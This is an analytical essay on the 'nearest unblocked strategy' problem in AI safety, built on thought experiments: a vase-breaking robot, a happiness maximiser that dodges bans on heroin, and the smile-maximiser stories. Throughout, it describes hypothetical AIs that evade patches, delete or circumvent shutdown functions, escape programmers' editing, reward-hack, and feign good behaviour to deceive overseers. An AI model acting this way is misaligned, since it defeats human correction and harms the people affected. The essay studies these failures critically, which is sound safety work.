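# Thought experiments about the nearest unblocked strategy: forbidden drugs, forced smiles and indirect harm

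## What is a nearest unblocked strategy?

A nearest unblocked strategy is the action most like a forbidden one that still serves the agent's goal and falls outside the ban. For example, a cleaning robot that is forbidden to break white vases might break a blue one on its next round. Writers on AI safety have used the term since the mid-2010s for a difficulty they expect when people try to make an AI system safe by ruling out its bad actions one at a time. They usually explain it through short thought experiments. In the best known, programmers forbid an AI to give people heroin and then find that it turns to other drugs. The vase example comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* (2017), a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The fullest general account is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence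 Research Institute (MIRI), wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital.

An agent's *objective* is the rule that scores outcomes for it. Writers call it a utility function when they express it as a number for the agent to make large. A *maximiser* is an agent that takes the highest-scoring option it can find. No real agent can consider everything, and its *option space* is the set of actions and plans it can think of at its present level of ability. *Search* is any process that generates options and keeps those that score well. It can happen while a system runs, as when a chess program compares moves, or during training, when the training procedure strengthens behaviour that has scored well.

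A *penalty term* is an amount subtracted from the score whenever a listed kind of event occurs, such as 100 points for each broken white vase. A *patch* is a penalty or prohibition that people add after seeing or foreseeing a particular bad behaviour. Armstrong treats penalties and prohibitions as similar. Programmers can tell the agent to maximise its reward subject to a constraint, or they can change the reward so that the bad behaviour no longer increases the total. A large enough penalty affects a maximiser's behaviour in much the same way as a ban.

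### The general scheme

Yudkowsky describes the process in rounds. In round i, the agent has an objective Uᵢ, and the best option within its reach is Xᵢ. People dislike Xᵢ, so they add a penalty term Pᵢ to Uᵢ to exclude the bad part of the option space. Under the new objective, Uᵢ₊₁, the agent's best option is Xᵢ∗, which seems acceptable. Then the agent becomes more capable, and its option space grows to include Xᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid the penalty, and scores higher than Xᵢ∗. The agent switches to Xᵢ₊₁, people add another penalty, Pᵢ₊₁, and the next round begins.

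For example, suppose the vase robot's objective counts only rooms cleaned per hour, and the patch subtracts 100 points for breaking a white vase.

| Option | Score before the patch | Score after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Walk round the furniture | 6 | 6 |
| Cut through the sitting room and break a white vase | 10 | −90 |
| Cut through the dining room and break a blue vase (possible only after an upgrade) | not yet an option | 9 |

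Before the patch, the robot cuts through the sitting room because that route scores 10 and walking round the furniture scores only 6. The patch lowers the sitting room route's score to −90, so the robot walks round the furniture, and anyone who tested it at this stage would conclude that the patch had worked. A software upgrade then allows the robot to plan a route through the dining room. This route scores 9 because the penalty does not apply to it, so the robot takes it and breaks the blue vase.

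A heavier penalty would have made no difference, because the dining-room route never triggers it. Even if the programmers had taken off a million points for each white vase, that route would still score 9. The outcome depends on whether some unpenalised bad option outscores the best acceptable one, as it does here by 9 to 6. If careful cleaning had scored 9.5, the robot would have kept walking round the furniture after the upgrade, despite the gap in the ban.

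Armstrong argues that the replacement is likely to resemble the forbidden action. The agent was attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored well, and there are likely to be other high-scoring behaviours close to it. In the example, both bad routes score well because they are short cuts. Since the resemblance is only likely, Yudkowsky hedges his definition by writing that the next-best option "may be" a very similar one. The robot's first replacement for the sitting-room route was to walk round the furniture, which is a different and harmless way of cleaning.

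The robot ranks its options by the stated goal. When a patch removes the options at the top of the ranking, the robot takes the next one, which may be similar to what the patch removed. It doesn't have to want broken vases for this to happen. In an earlier draft of his page, preserved in the edit history on LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, Yudkowsky writes that the agent has no hidden preference for the undesirable feature and is not "secretly an evil genie".

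### The narrow ban and the growing option space

The pattern arises when people define a ban too narrowly and the range of available options later grows. Neither factor produces the whole pattern alone, and it helps to distinguish them because they have different remedies.

Suppose the ban is narrow but the option space never grows. In the example the robot then has two routes for ever. The ban still fails to mention blue vases, and this never matters, since no route past a blue vase is open. Armstrong's own telling might seem to contradict this, because he mentions no upgrade: the programmers forbid breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one the next time it acts, and they go on to forbid red, mauve-turquoise and black ones with cloisonné enamel. A narrow ban can certainly fail at once if a neighbouring bad option is already open. But such failures come straight after the patch, while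 the programmers are presumably watching, and in a fixed and reasonably small option space they run out. A house holds only so many vases. Yudkowsky's worry is about a system that passes its tests and goes wrong later, and for that the option space has to grow. (If the options are numerous enough to outlast the programmers' patience, a fixed option space offers little comfort either, which is one reason why his argument assumes a complicated domain.)

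Now suppose the robot gains options but the ban has the right breadth from the start, so that the robot loses 100 points for breaking anything its owners would mind losing. The upgrade opens the dining-room route, but the route scores −91, so the robot ignores it. Further upgrades can lead it to faster ways of cleaning but, as far as breakages are concerned, only to harmless ones. Yudkowsky agrees that if people could encode everything they care about, the single instruction to do X but not low-value X would rule out every strategy they wanted to avoid.

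He doubts that they can because everyday words stand for complicated concepts. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it describes is very complicated, and a list of forbidden chemicals will cover only part of it. A programmer who writes a ban feels that the concept is simple because the word is.

Armstrong's post is about fixing this defect. He suggests that instead of writing endless patches, the programmers could give the robot the first few and have it learn what general behaviour the patches are meant to rule out, so that it works out "don't break vases" by itself. He notes that even the first patch takes some learning, since the robot has to recognise white vases in all locations and lighting. The ambitious version would start from a mixed list (don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, don't obey a drunk person's orders) and have the system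 infer a prohibition as far from the list as not imprisoning small children. Armstrong leaves open whether this can work, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead. He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

One commenter objected that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break the other vases, and asked why anyone would patch a human-level AI at a lower level of abstraction than that. The reply was that the patches illustrate the point and are not realistic examples. That seems fair as far as it goes, but the objection does show how much the problem depends on the ban being narrow. A listener who generalises from one rebuke has in effect received a much wider ban than the words expressed.

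As a remedy, Yudkowsky would limit an AI to conservative categories of strategies that people have actively approved, rather than let it choose from a constantly expanding space of everything conceivable minus a list of exclusions. A new capability would then add nothing to what the AI may do until somebody approves it. However, the AI would also forgo good new options, and people would still have to draw the boundary of what they approve.

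In at least one real case, a patch and new options arrived together. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko helped to design fleets for a naval wargame, and a commenter on Armstrong's post quotes his account of it. The rules required each fleet to keep back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics suggested using warships as the tenders, so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors disliked the result and changed the rules to slow the exchange from 1982. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

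Sinking the damaged ship rid the fleet of it, roughly as swapping it had done, so the case fits the scheme reasonably well, although the new options came from the rule change itself and not from any gain in the program's ability. It is also a single case, from a game whose purpose is to find strong designs within fixed rules. Lenat writes that the heuristic led "us" to consider the warships, so a person was part of the search.

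### The name, and "patch resistance"

Yudkowsky's Arbital page was most likely written between 2014 and 2017. He first proposed the site around the summer of 2014. Armstrong's post introduces the nearest unblocked strategy problem as an existing idea and gives it an abbreviation, so the name was in use by the time of that post. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, dates the post to 23 February 2017. Earlier drafts call the idea "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor". *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* recounts that Arbital's makers had hoped to build a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and the LessWrong team later worked with MIRI to move its public pages to LessWrong.

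Arbital's companion page, *Patch resistance*, describes the wider category. Calling a problem *patch-resistant* means believing that most simple fixes will fail to remove it and will only make it reappear somewhere else. The page traces most alleged cases to one of two sources. Sometimes the behaviour people want is too complicated to specify with simple concepts, as with "poisonous". In other cases, the behaviour they are trying to stop is useful for almost any goal, so the agent has a reason to find its way back to it.

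The page's example of a behaviour with such general uses is an AI with a shutdown button:

- Programmers write a shutdown function into the AI's code. Once the AI can modify itself it deletes the function, because it can achieve its goals better if nobody switches it off.
- They take off a million points for deleting the function or preventing it from operating. The AI writes a new function that restarts it after the shutdown has finished.
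- They take off a million points for operating after a shutdown. The AI builds a separate agent that pursues the same goals while the AI itself is technically off.

A patch-resistant problem may still be soluble. According to an earlier draft in LessWrong's edit history, the label is relative to the state of the art. On that account, someone can call the nearest unblocked strategy patch-resistant while believing that a goal system with full coverage is possible and would prevent most instances, as long as they also believe that nobody yet knows how to build one.

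The page describes a precedent from the history of AI. Either a burglar or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, so an alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who represented everything in first-order logic could not capture this pattern compactly, and they devised increasingly intricate logics full of special cases. Causal models and Bayesian networks, which represent how causes combine, later handled it in a few lines. On this reading, a growing number of patches is a sign that the representation lacks some structure. It is encouraging that researchers eventually found the structure in this case, but Yudkowsky doubts that human values will turn out so well, because he thinks they have many independent parts and getting one right does not make the others right. He also expects anything that people had to patch until it worked at one level of capability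 to break badly at a much higher one. He bases this prediction on the scheme, and the page gives no measurements to support it.

### What a thought experiment of this kind can show

Thought experiments are a good way to answer many people's first response to a story about a misbehaving AI, which is that the programmers should just exclude that behaviour. The writer describes a situation, applies the proposed fix and works out the consequences. If the fix fails there, it does not work in general, and anyone who still relies on it has to explain which feature of the situation will be absent in practice.

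Yudkowsky strengthens his case by granting the programmers several advantages. In his story they succeed in installing the goal they chose, notice each bad plan before the AI carries it out, and edit the objective without resistance until late on. Their patches still fail. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that the agent takes the best-scoring option from a rich and growing supply. If we accept every step, the story shows that patching fails for agents of that kind, but not how many real systems are like that, or how often a similar but unpenalised plan actually outscores the acceptable options.

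A comment exchange beneath the page concerns this gap. Paul, evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, found the concern sensible but read it as a *reductio* against the approach of building an AI to pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise X with an ad hoc penalty for bad solutions, "because that looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky had trouble finding a proposition on which they differed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced agents will take the maximum of anything over a rich space. He expected that they will, and thought Christiano expected that they won't. More stories of the same type would not settle that question, because they are all built on the assumption that advanced agents will do this.

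Yudkowsky offers one piece of evidence from outside the thought experiments. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses that expect no punishment for obeying only the letter of the law very often switch to a similar practice that barely complies. This shows that the pattern occurs among people, though he calls people obeying the law a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms.

Christiano's expectation about what people would build looks too optimistic, at least about the form of the objective. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training AI agents by reward, recommends keeping a reward for completing the task and adding penalties for specific bad actions that a machine can check, such as running a destructive command. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) is even closer to Yudkowsky's rounds. To reduce reward hacking, where a model earns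 a high score in a way the designers did not want, its method adds penalties during training as it discovers new bad behaviours, in tasks that include clinical counselling. Neither design shows that the trained model is a maximiser in the sense the stories require. But with these designs, researchers can now observe what a model does after each penalty is added and count how often the next bad behaviour closely resembles the last.

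## What happens when a happiness maximiser is forbidden to drug people?

In Yudkowsky's heroin story, each time the programmers penalise one of the AI's plans, the AI drops that plan and finds another way to put people's brains into much the same state. He tells the story on Arbital in answer to some very early proposals for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The proposals were to give AIs the goal of producing human happiness, which the programmers in the story install as a utility function over the states of human brains.

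At first, the AI organises files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Encouraged, the programmers improve it and add computing power. As it comes to understand the world better, its options grow to include giving people heroin, and it starts planning how to do so. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 utilons (arbitrary units of utility) for any event in which the AI gives humans heroin.

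### Six ways round the bans

The AI makes six more plans. Each row of the table gives the programmers' newest ban and the plan that follows it. Earlier bans stay in force.

| Newest ban | The AI's next plan | What the plan changes | What the ban fails to mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine | The substance | Every other drug |
| The AI giving people any drug on the current schedule of prohibited drugs | Research a new happiness drug | The substance again | Drugs that nobody has invented yet |
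| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Build a separate machine to give them heroin | The administrator | Other machines |
| Any machine forcibly giving people heroin | Pay humans to give it | The intermediary | Human beings acting for the AI |
| Anyone, human or AI, giving people happiness-producing drugs against their will | Run an advertising campaign for heroin | Consent | Drugs that people take willingly after persuasion |
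| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates | The mechanism | Happiness of the same kind without a drug |

After the ban on persuasion, the AI goes back to the landladies' rubbish and all seems well. It grows more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it notices the last option in the table, in which the altered people would lie twitching while the AI looked after their bodies to keep them happy.

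These plans involve increasingly different acts, from an injection to an advertising campaign, but they have similar results in the brain. The AI's objective scores brain states regardless of how they come about, while the programmers' bans cover acts, specifying who gives what to whom and whether by force. The last plan involves no drug, but the body's own opiates act on the same receptors as heroin, so by the AI's measure the plan is probably a closer substitute for heroin than cocaine was.

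The programmers might have done better to ban the result. A single penalty for flooding anyone's opioid receptors, by any route, would have covered the heroin, the separate machine, the paid humans, the advertising campaign and the altered brains. But it would still have allowed cocaine, which works mainly through dopamine, and it would have penalised giving patients morphine after an operation.

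The programmers' fifth ban is too broad. It covers drugs that anyone gives to people against their will, which includes some treatment in psychiatric hospitals. The AI would lose 100 utilons whenever a nurse gave such a treatment, so it could raise its score by closing the ward. Yudkowsky has the programmers adjust the ban until the AI is no longer trying to shut down "at least the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals". The first bans could not have had this effect, because they penalised only what the AI did itself. Extending a penalty to other people's conduct closes a gap but also gives the AI a reason to interfere with those people.

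In Yudkowsky's general scheme, each patch is followed by a quiet period that lasts until the AI has more options. Only three of the six plans fit this scheme. He mentions a gain in ability before the cocaine, the new drug and the altered brains. He mentions none before the separate machine, the paid humans or the advertising campaign, where the AI works out its next plan under the new rules. Those three options were apparently open already, so they show only that the bans were narrow. The worry about a system that passes its tests and goes wrong later depends on the other three plans, especially the altered brains, which is the only plan the programmers can't answer with another patch.

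### What Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument

Yudkowsky marks several of his assumptions with the word "arguendo", meaning that he grants them for the sake of argument. Most of them favour the programmers:

- They can see the AI's plans before it carries them out, either because they can inspect its reasoning or because it has to check its plans with users.
- The AI does not deceive them.
- Until the end, it doesn't stop them editing its utility function. It has a reason to resist, as the AI with the shutdown button did, but it is not yet clever enough.
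- The definition of happiness is narrow enough that the AI does not simply build the tiniest possible brains and fill them with as much happiness as the available energy allows.

The last of these also allows the thought experiment to continue, since an AI that could fill the universe with tiny happy brains would have little reason to give people heroin. In an earlier draft, preserved on LessWrong, Yudkowsky avoided this outcome by supposing that the AI was not yet powerful enough to cause it.

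After these concessions, a critic cannot blame the result on a hidden plot or on programmers who weren't paying attention.

The assumption that the programmers install the goal successfully is harder to classify. It helps them by giving them exactly the goal they chose, but it also makes the heroin plan more likely, because the AI now maximises a single quantity and heroin raises that quantity. An AI that had merely picked up helpful habits from its training might never have started on that plan.

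The story also depends on other assumptions, not all of which Yudkowsky flags. The AI treats each patch, such as the ban on heroin, only as a change to its scores and never as evidence of what the programmers object to. Each new bad plan must also score higher than the AI's harmless work. This is plausible when the objective is felt happiness, because opiates produce much more of it than help with the rubbish does. It would be less plausible for an objective that harmless work already satisfied almost completely.

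The ending also depends on convenient timing. The AI escapes the programmers' control just before it thinks of altering brains. If the order had been reversed, the programmers would have seen the plan and added a seventh penalty, and the story would have continued. Yudkowsky concedes something similar when he writes that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely, hid nothing from the programmers, accepted their edits and did nothing disastrous in the meantime. He would not want to rely on that, and he thinks people should not start with an AI that maximises happiness by any method except the bad ones they have already excluded.

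One may also doubt that anyone would choose this goal. In the LessWrong draft, Yudkowsky remarked that programmers intelligent enough to make all the safeguards work seemed unlikely to be stupid enough to tell an AI to maximise human happiness. He later cut the remark, which resembles Christiano's objection that nobody would build such a system. This is a fair reason not to read the story as a forecast, but the patches still fail once an AI has the goal.

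### When the AI can afford the penalty

A fixed penalty of 100 utilons has a weakness that Yudkowsky never uses in the story. A maximiser adds up gains and losses, so it will still choose a penalised plan if the gain is large enough. Suppose the heroin plan scores h before the penalty and the best harmless option scores a. The penalty deters the AI only while h − a is below 100.

Suppose that helping landladies scores 20 and the heroin plan scores 70. The gain is 50, but the penalty lowers the heroin plan's score to −30, so the AI goes on helping landladies. Then an upgrade lets it keep people drugged and alive for longer, which raises the plan's score to 150.

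| Option | No penalty for heroin | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help landladies | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Give people heroin (before the upgrade) | 70 | −30 | −930 |
| Give people heroin (after the upgrade) | 150 | 50 | −850 |
| Give people cocaine (after the upgrade) | 140 | 140 | 140 |

If we set cocaine aside for now, the gain from heroin after the upgrade is 130, and the plan still scores 50 after the penalty. That is more than 20, so the AI gives people heroin. It does exactly what the programmers penalised and accepts the deduction, rather than exploiting a loophole.

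The programmers can fix this by raising the penalty. At 1,000, the heroin plan scores −850 and the AI returns to the landladies. But a higher penalty doesn't prevent evasion, as with the blue vase. Once cocaine is available, the AI chooses it, because it scores 140 under either penalty. The programmers could tell the two failures apart by recording deductions. A penalty that is too low leads to many deductions for heroin, whereas an AI that is evading the ban harms people without incurring any.

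The phrase "any event" could also make the penalty too small. If giving heroin to a whole town counts as one event, the AI loses 100 utilons once but gains some from every resident. At the earlier figure of 70 utilons a person, drugging just two people would yield a net 40, more than the 20 from the landladies. To prevent this, the programmers would have to apply the penalty to each person or each dose.

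If the designers set an enormous penalty to avoid working out the right size, an AI that allows for uncertainty may reject actions that have only a small chance of incurring it, because it multiplies the penalty by that chance. Suppose the penalty is a million utilons, and the AI sees a one in 10,000 chance that visiting a landlady will somehow end with it supplying heroin. The expected loss is 100 utilons and the gain is 20, so the AI does not visit her.

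An enormous penalty does not prevent evasion either, as Yudkowsky had already illustrated in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, somebody in a wheelchair tries to get their mother out of a burning building with an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her shattered body into the air. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it carries a huge penalty. This is supposed to steer the device away from anything the user would regret, but a falling beam crushes the user before they can press the button, so the penalty never applies.

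### Why "not low-value happiness" is a long instruction

Many readers will now want to tell the AI to produce happiness, but not that kind. In Arbital's *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* (2016), Yudkowsky tries to explain why this feels like a short instruction. He suggests that our brains work out how good an outcome is and present the answer as a simple quantity, so the badness of drugged bliss seems like a plain fact, and we expect an AI to learn it as easily as the difference between red and blue objects. Similarly, the word "poisonous" sounds simple but covers a complicated set of molecules, and "low-value" has to cover far more than molecules.

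Yudkowsky's underlying premise is that human values are complex, meaning that even their shortest complete description is long. He defends it in Arbital's *Complexity of value* (2016), arguing that an AI would need a large amount of data in its utility function to do the right thing without further information from people.

One reason is that people value many different things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky argues that attempts to reduce such values to happiness usually fail once an agent has better ways to produce happiness. A weak happiness maximiser might give people a little more freedom because it would cheer them up, but a powerful one could set their brains to maximum happiness directly and would then have no reason to give them freedom.

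He also argues from the mathematics of compression. Most long strings of data have no short description, and he notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. (The true proportion is far smaller, at most about 1 in 2⁸⁰, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits.) He concludes that we should expect any attempt to reduce human values to a simple principle to fail. This seems to me the weakest part of the case, because the calculation applies to random strings, while human values came from evolution and culture, which may have given them a good deal of structure.

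To convey how many separate facts "worthwhile happiness" might involve, Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining it to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. When told that relationships ought to be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. The questions continue because each answer contains something the AI could not have derived from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that may still help the intuition.

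The same thing happens with the Outcome Pump. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky describes the wish growing into a giant lookup table that records the user's verdict on every possible course of events.

If the complete list is very long, the programmers in the heroin story will not finish it, but an AI might still acquire the concept of low-value happiness in some other way. Yudkowsky compares the difficulty of coding "worthwhile happiness" by hand with that of writing a formal rule to recognise pictures of cats, which he calls impossible. But engineers did not need such a rule to build systems that recognise cats, because they trained the systems on labelled pictures.

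Matthew Barnett draws this conclusion in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He thinks the complexity of value shows that an AI must learn human values rather than be given a hand-written utility function, but is little evidence about whether alignment is hard. He quotes a technical agenda in which MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, also uses the cat example and infers that people could build agents that learn values from training data.

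Yudkowsky may not disagree on this point. In a 2024 comment, available on GreaterWrong, he explains that the Outcome Pump story is about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, not how hard it is to put it there. He uses 13,333 bits as an illustrative figure and adds that the story isn't meant to rule out people simply entering 13,333 yes-or-no answers, which would be a small dataset by machine learning standards. He does believe it is hard to get a powerful system to act on such information, but he needs a separate argument for that.

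Yudkowsky's heroin page on Arbital goes further on learning than the comment does. He writes that a set of examples labelled "not the kind of X we mean" would be unlikely to cover all the dimensions that matter. The danger is greater if values are fragile, so that small omissions do great damage. He suggests that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes in a full definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value if the missing bytes were the ones that required somebody to be conscious of the happiness.

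In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that learning systems make mistakes of that kind. She points out that a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet a child drawing from memory might leave the nose out. Image generators trained on photographs almost never do. She thinks someone writing down human values from memory might likewise leave out a whole component, but that a system trained on plenty of data would make smaller errors. She also says she cannot describe a utility function that is very close to a human one and still disastrous.

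This is a good reply to the example of the missing 50 bytes, but it is less reassuring about a maximiser. An image generator mostly produces ordinary faces, like the many it was trained on, whereas a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest under its learned concept. That may be unlike anything in the training data, and the concept is least reliable in such cases.

The heroin story can also illustrate how the problem changes when the AI learns from examples. Suppose the programmers, instead of writing penalties, label the first six bad plans as examples of what they don't want. All six involve a drug, from the heroin to the advertising campaign. An AI could learn from them that it should keep people away from drugs, or that it should not make people happy by bypassing their judgement. Both lessons fit all six examples, but only the second forbids altering people's brains without drugs.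 Another hundred examples involving drugs would not help the AI choose between the lessons, but one without a drug, such as a wire in the pleasure centre, would rule out the first. Most people would draw the second lesson without that example, because they already know a great deal about what other people object to. Whether trained networks would do the same has to be tested by experiment.

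## What do the smile and sedation stories add?

The smile story began as an objection to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He suggested training machines on human expressions until they could recognise happiness. In the story, people build an AI to make them smile, and it ends up fixing their faces in smiles or filling space with imitation faces.

### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

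In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling robots by laws, because laws are always ambiguous and he could imagine "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He preferred to give machines emotions, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

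Hibbard saw that a machine that crudely maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people score 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, their average is 6, but if the third person dies, the average rises to 8.5. He instead took as his model a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention where it is needed.

Yudkowsky attacked this approach in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He argued that an AI with such values could satisfy them with euphoride, a fictional happiness drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its behaviour, and so would come to equate happiness with things like family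 life, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with things like loneliness and drug addiction. He compared such a mind to a baby, whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich attachment to its mother. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This reply makes it plausible that the AI would know what makes people happy. However, if the AI's reward comes from expressions, a better model of the world mainly helps it find whatever produces the most expressions, and a factory making mannequins may produce more of them than family life does. Hibbard's own example supports this point, because a recording would give him the sound, and if he doesn't want one, he must value something besides the sound. People evidently do move from simple values to richer ones, but neither man had evidence about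 whether a machine trained on expressions would do the same.

The two men resumed the argument in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In it, he asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as those faces, and whether a superintelligence with that network as its values would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thinks most lay people would agree with Hibbard.

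### Recognising a smile and valuing one

Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard had confused two abilities. Discriminating between two pictures means detecting that they differ, which any computer can do by comparing pixels. Classifying them means deciding whether each one counts as a smile. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, but he denied that it would therefore classify the smiley as Hibbard wanted.

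Suppose the training data contains three smiles, labelled as positive examples, and an assortment of frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled as negative ones. The AI later encounters a molecular smiley face. Like the labelled drug plans in the heroin story, these labels fit two different rules, one that counts the smiley as a smile and one that does not. To show how many such rules there are, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* counts the possible classifications of black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and each can be positive or negative, so the number of classifications is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

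The same calculation is easier to follow for images of two by two pixels. Four pixels make 16 possible images and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways of classifying them. Each label halves the number of classifications that still fit, so after ten labelled images 64 are left. The learner's choice among these depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well.

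This proves less than it may appear to, because the same count applies to pictures of cats, which trained networks recognise well. A network's bias can evidently suit the task. As an example of a bias that doesn't, Yudkowsky tells of an army network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. He says he never found an original source and that the story may not be true.

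His *Mona Lisa* example is a better argument. Someone classifying artworks would say that she is smiling, but someone choosing values for a superintelligence wouldn't want it to count a painted smile. The right answer depends on what the classification is for, which can't be learned from the picture. Hibbard (2006) had promised recognition more accurate than that of present-day humans, but accuracy has no clear meaning in these cases until somebody has decided what should count.

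Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard that the AI's concept of a smile matches his own in every case. The AI would behave well while it was weak, because it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This version avoids the charge of contradiction, because the AI classifies every smile correctly. The design still fails, because people wanted happiness and the smile was only a sign of it.

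A commenter on the essay questioned its account of the AI's early good behaviour. If the AI's score rises with each smile, the few smiles it gets from its programmers are trivial compared with the number it could produce in even a short time once it can copy faces. The commenter therefore expected that once the AI understood its situation, it would behave well mainly to deceive the programmers. The original account is simpler because it requires only that the AI cannot yet do anything worse, while the commenter's also requires the AI to plan for the time when it can.

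By 2006, Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of happiness. He had suggested in 2004 that people's expressions of agreement should train the AI's idea of happiness, which would then reinforce its other behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would mass-produce whatever it classed as programmers expressing agreement. Hibbard also listed several safeguards, which Yudkowsky quotes and compares to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. One was to count dead people as maximally unhappy, and the table applies it to the three people from the earlier example.

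| Outcome | Individual scores | Average of the living | Average with the dead counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 6 |
| The unhappy person dies | 9, 8 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| The AI stimulates everyone's pleasure centres | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |

The safeguard works, since a death now lowers the average from 6 to 5.7, but it makes no difference to the last row. Hibbard's other safeguards included having the AI learn what produces long-term happiness in each person. That would probably exclude crude imitations of a smile, but it might not exclude stimulation that kept people elated for life.

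### Bostrom's sequence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the smile case into a sequence to illustrate *perverse instantiation*, his term for fulfilling a stated goal in a way the people who set it did not intend. A summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) places the first two steps on page 120 of the book. The table gives the sequence as the summary describes it.

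| Goal | What the AI does | How the programmers changed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Make people smile | Paralyses their facial muscles in a permanent smile | This is the original goal |
| Make them smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles | They added a ban |
| Make them happy | Puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains | They replaced the measure |

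Only the second step is a nearest unblocked strategy, because in the first the programmers haven't yet forbidden anything. In the first step, they choose a poor measure of what they want, and the AI finds the easiest way to satisfy it. In the second, they keep the measure but forbid one way of satisfying it, so the AI takes the nearest way that remains. A smile normally starts in the brain, which sends signals through the nerves to the muscles. The programmers block interference with the muscles, so the AI interferes at an earlier point in that chain.

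The programmers need the word "directly", even though it creates the gap. A smile at a joke also uses the facial muscles, so a ban on affecting those muscles in any way would prevent the AI from telling jokes. To separate jokes from brain stimulation, the programmers would have to say which causes of a smile are acceptable. They might do better to ask why they wanted smiles at all, as they do when they change the goal to happiness. That replaces the measure instead of patching it, but it fails for the same reason as the goal in the heroin story.

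The two kinds of failure have different remedies. A ban on paralysing faces does not make smiles a better measure of happiness. A better measure can make many bans unnecessary, but only if it covers enough of what people care about. We can tell the two failures apart by asking what the AI would have done without the ban. It would have paralysed faces, so it turned to brain stimulation because of the ban. The molecular smiley faces in Yudkowsky's story are not a response to a patch, since nobody had added one.

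The stories also vary in how much the AI has to change its strategy. An AI that has already paralysed faces, or planned to, makes only a small change when it targets the brain areas that control them, because it keeps the same goal, victims and general method. Switching from heroin to cocaine is a similarly small change. Going from telling jokes to tiling the galaxy with molecular faces requires much stronger assumptions. The AI has to find an outcome that looks nothing like its earlier work, predict correctly that it will score well, and acquire the means to bring it about. Evidence that a system makes small changes to get around a ban would support Bostrom's second step but do little to show that the system would jump to a remote optimum.

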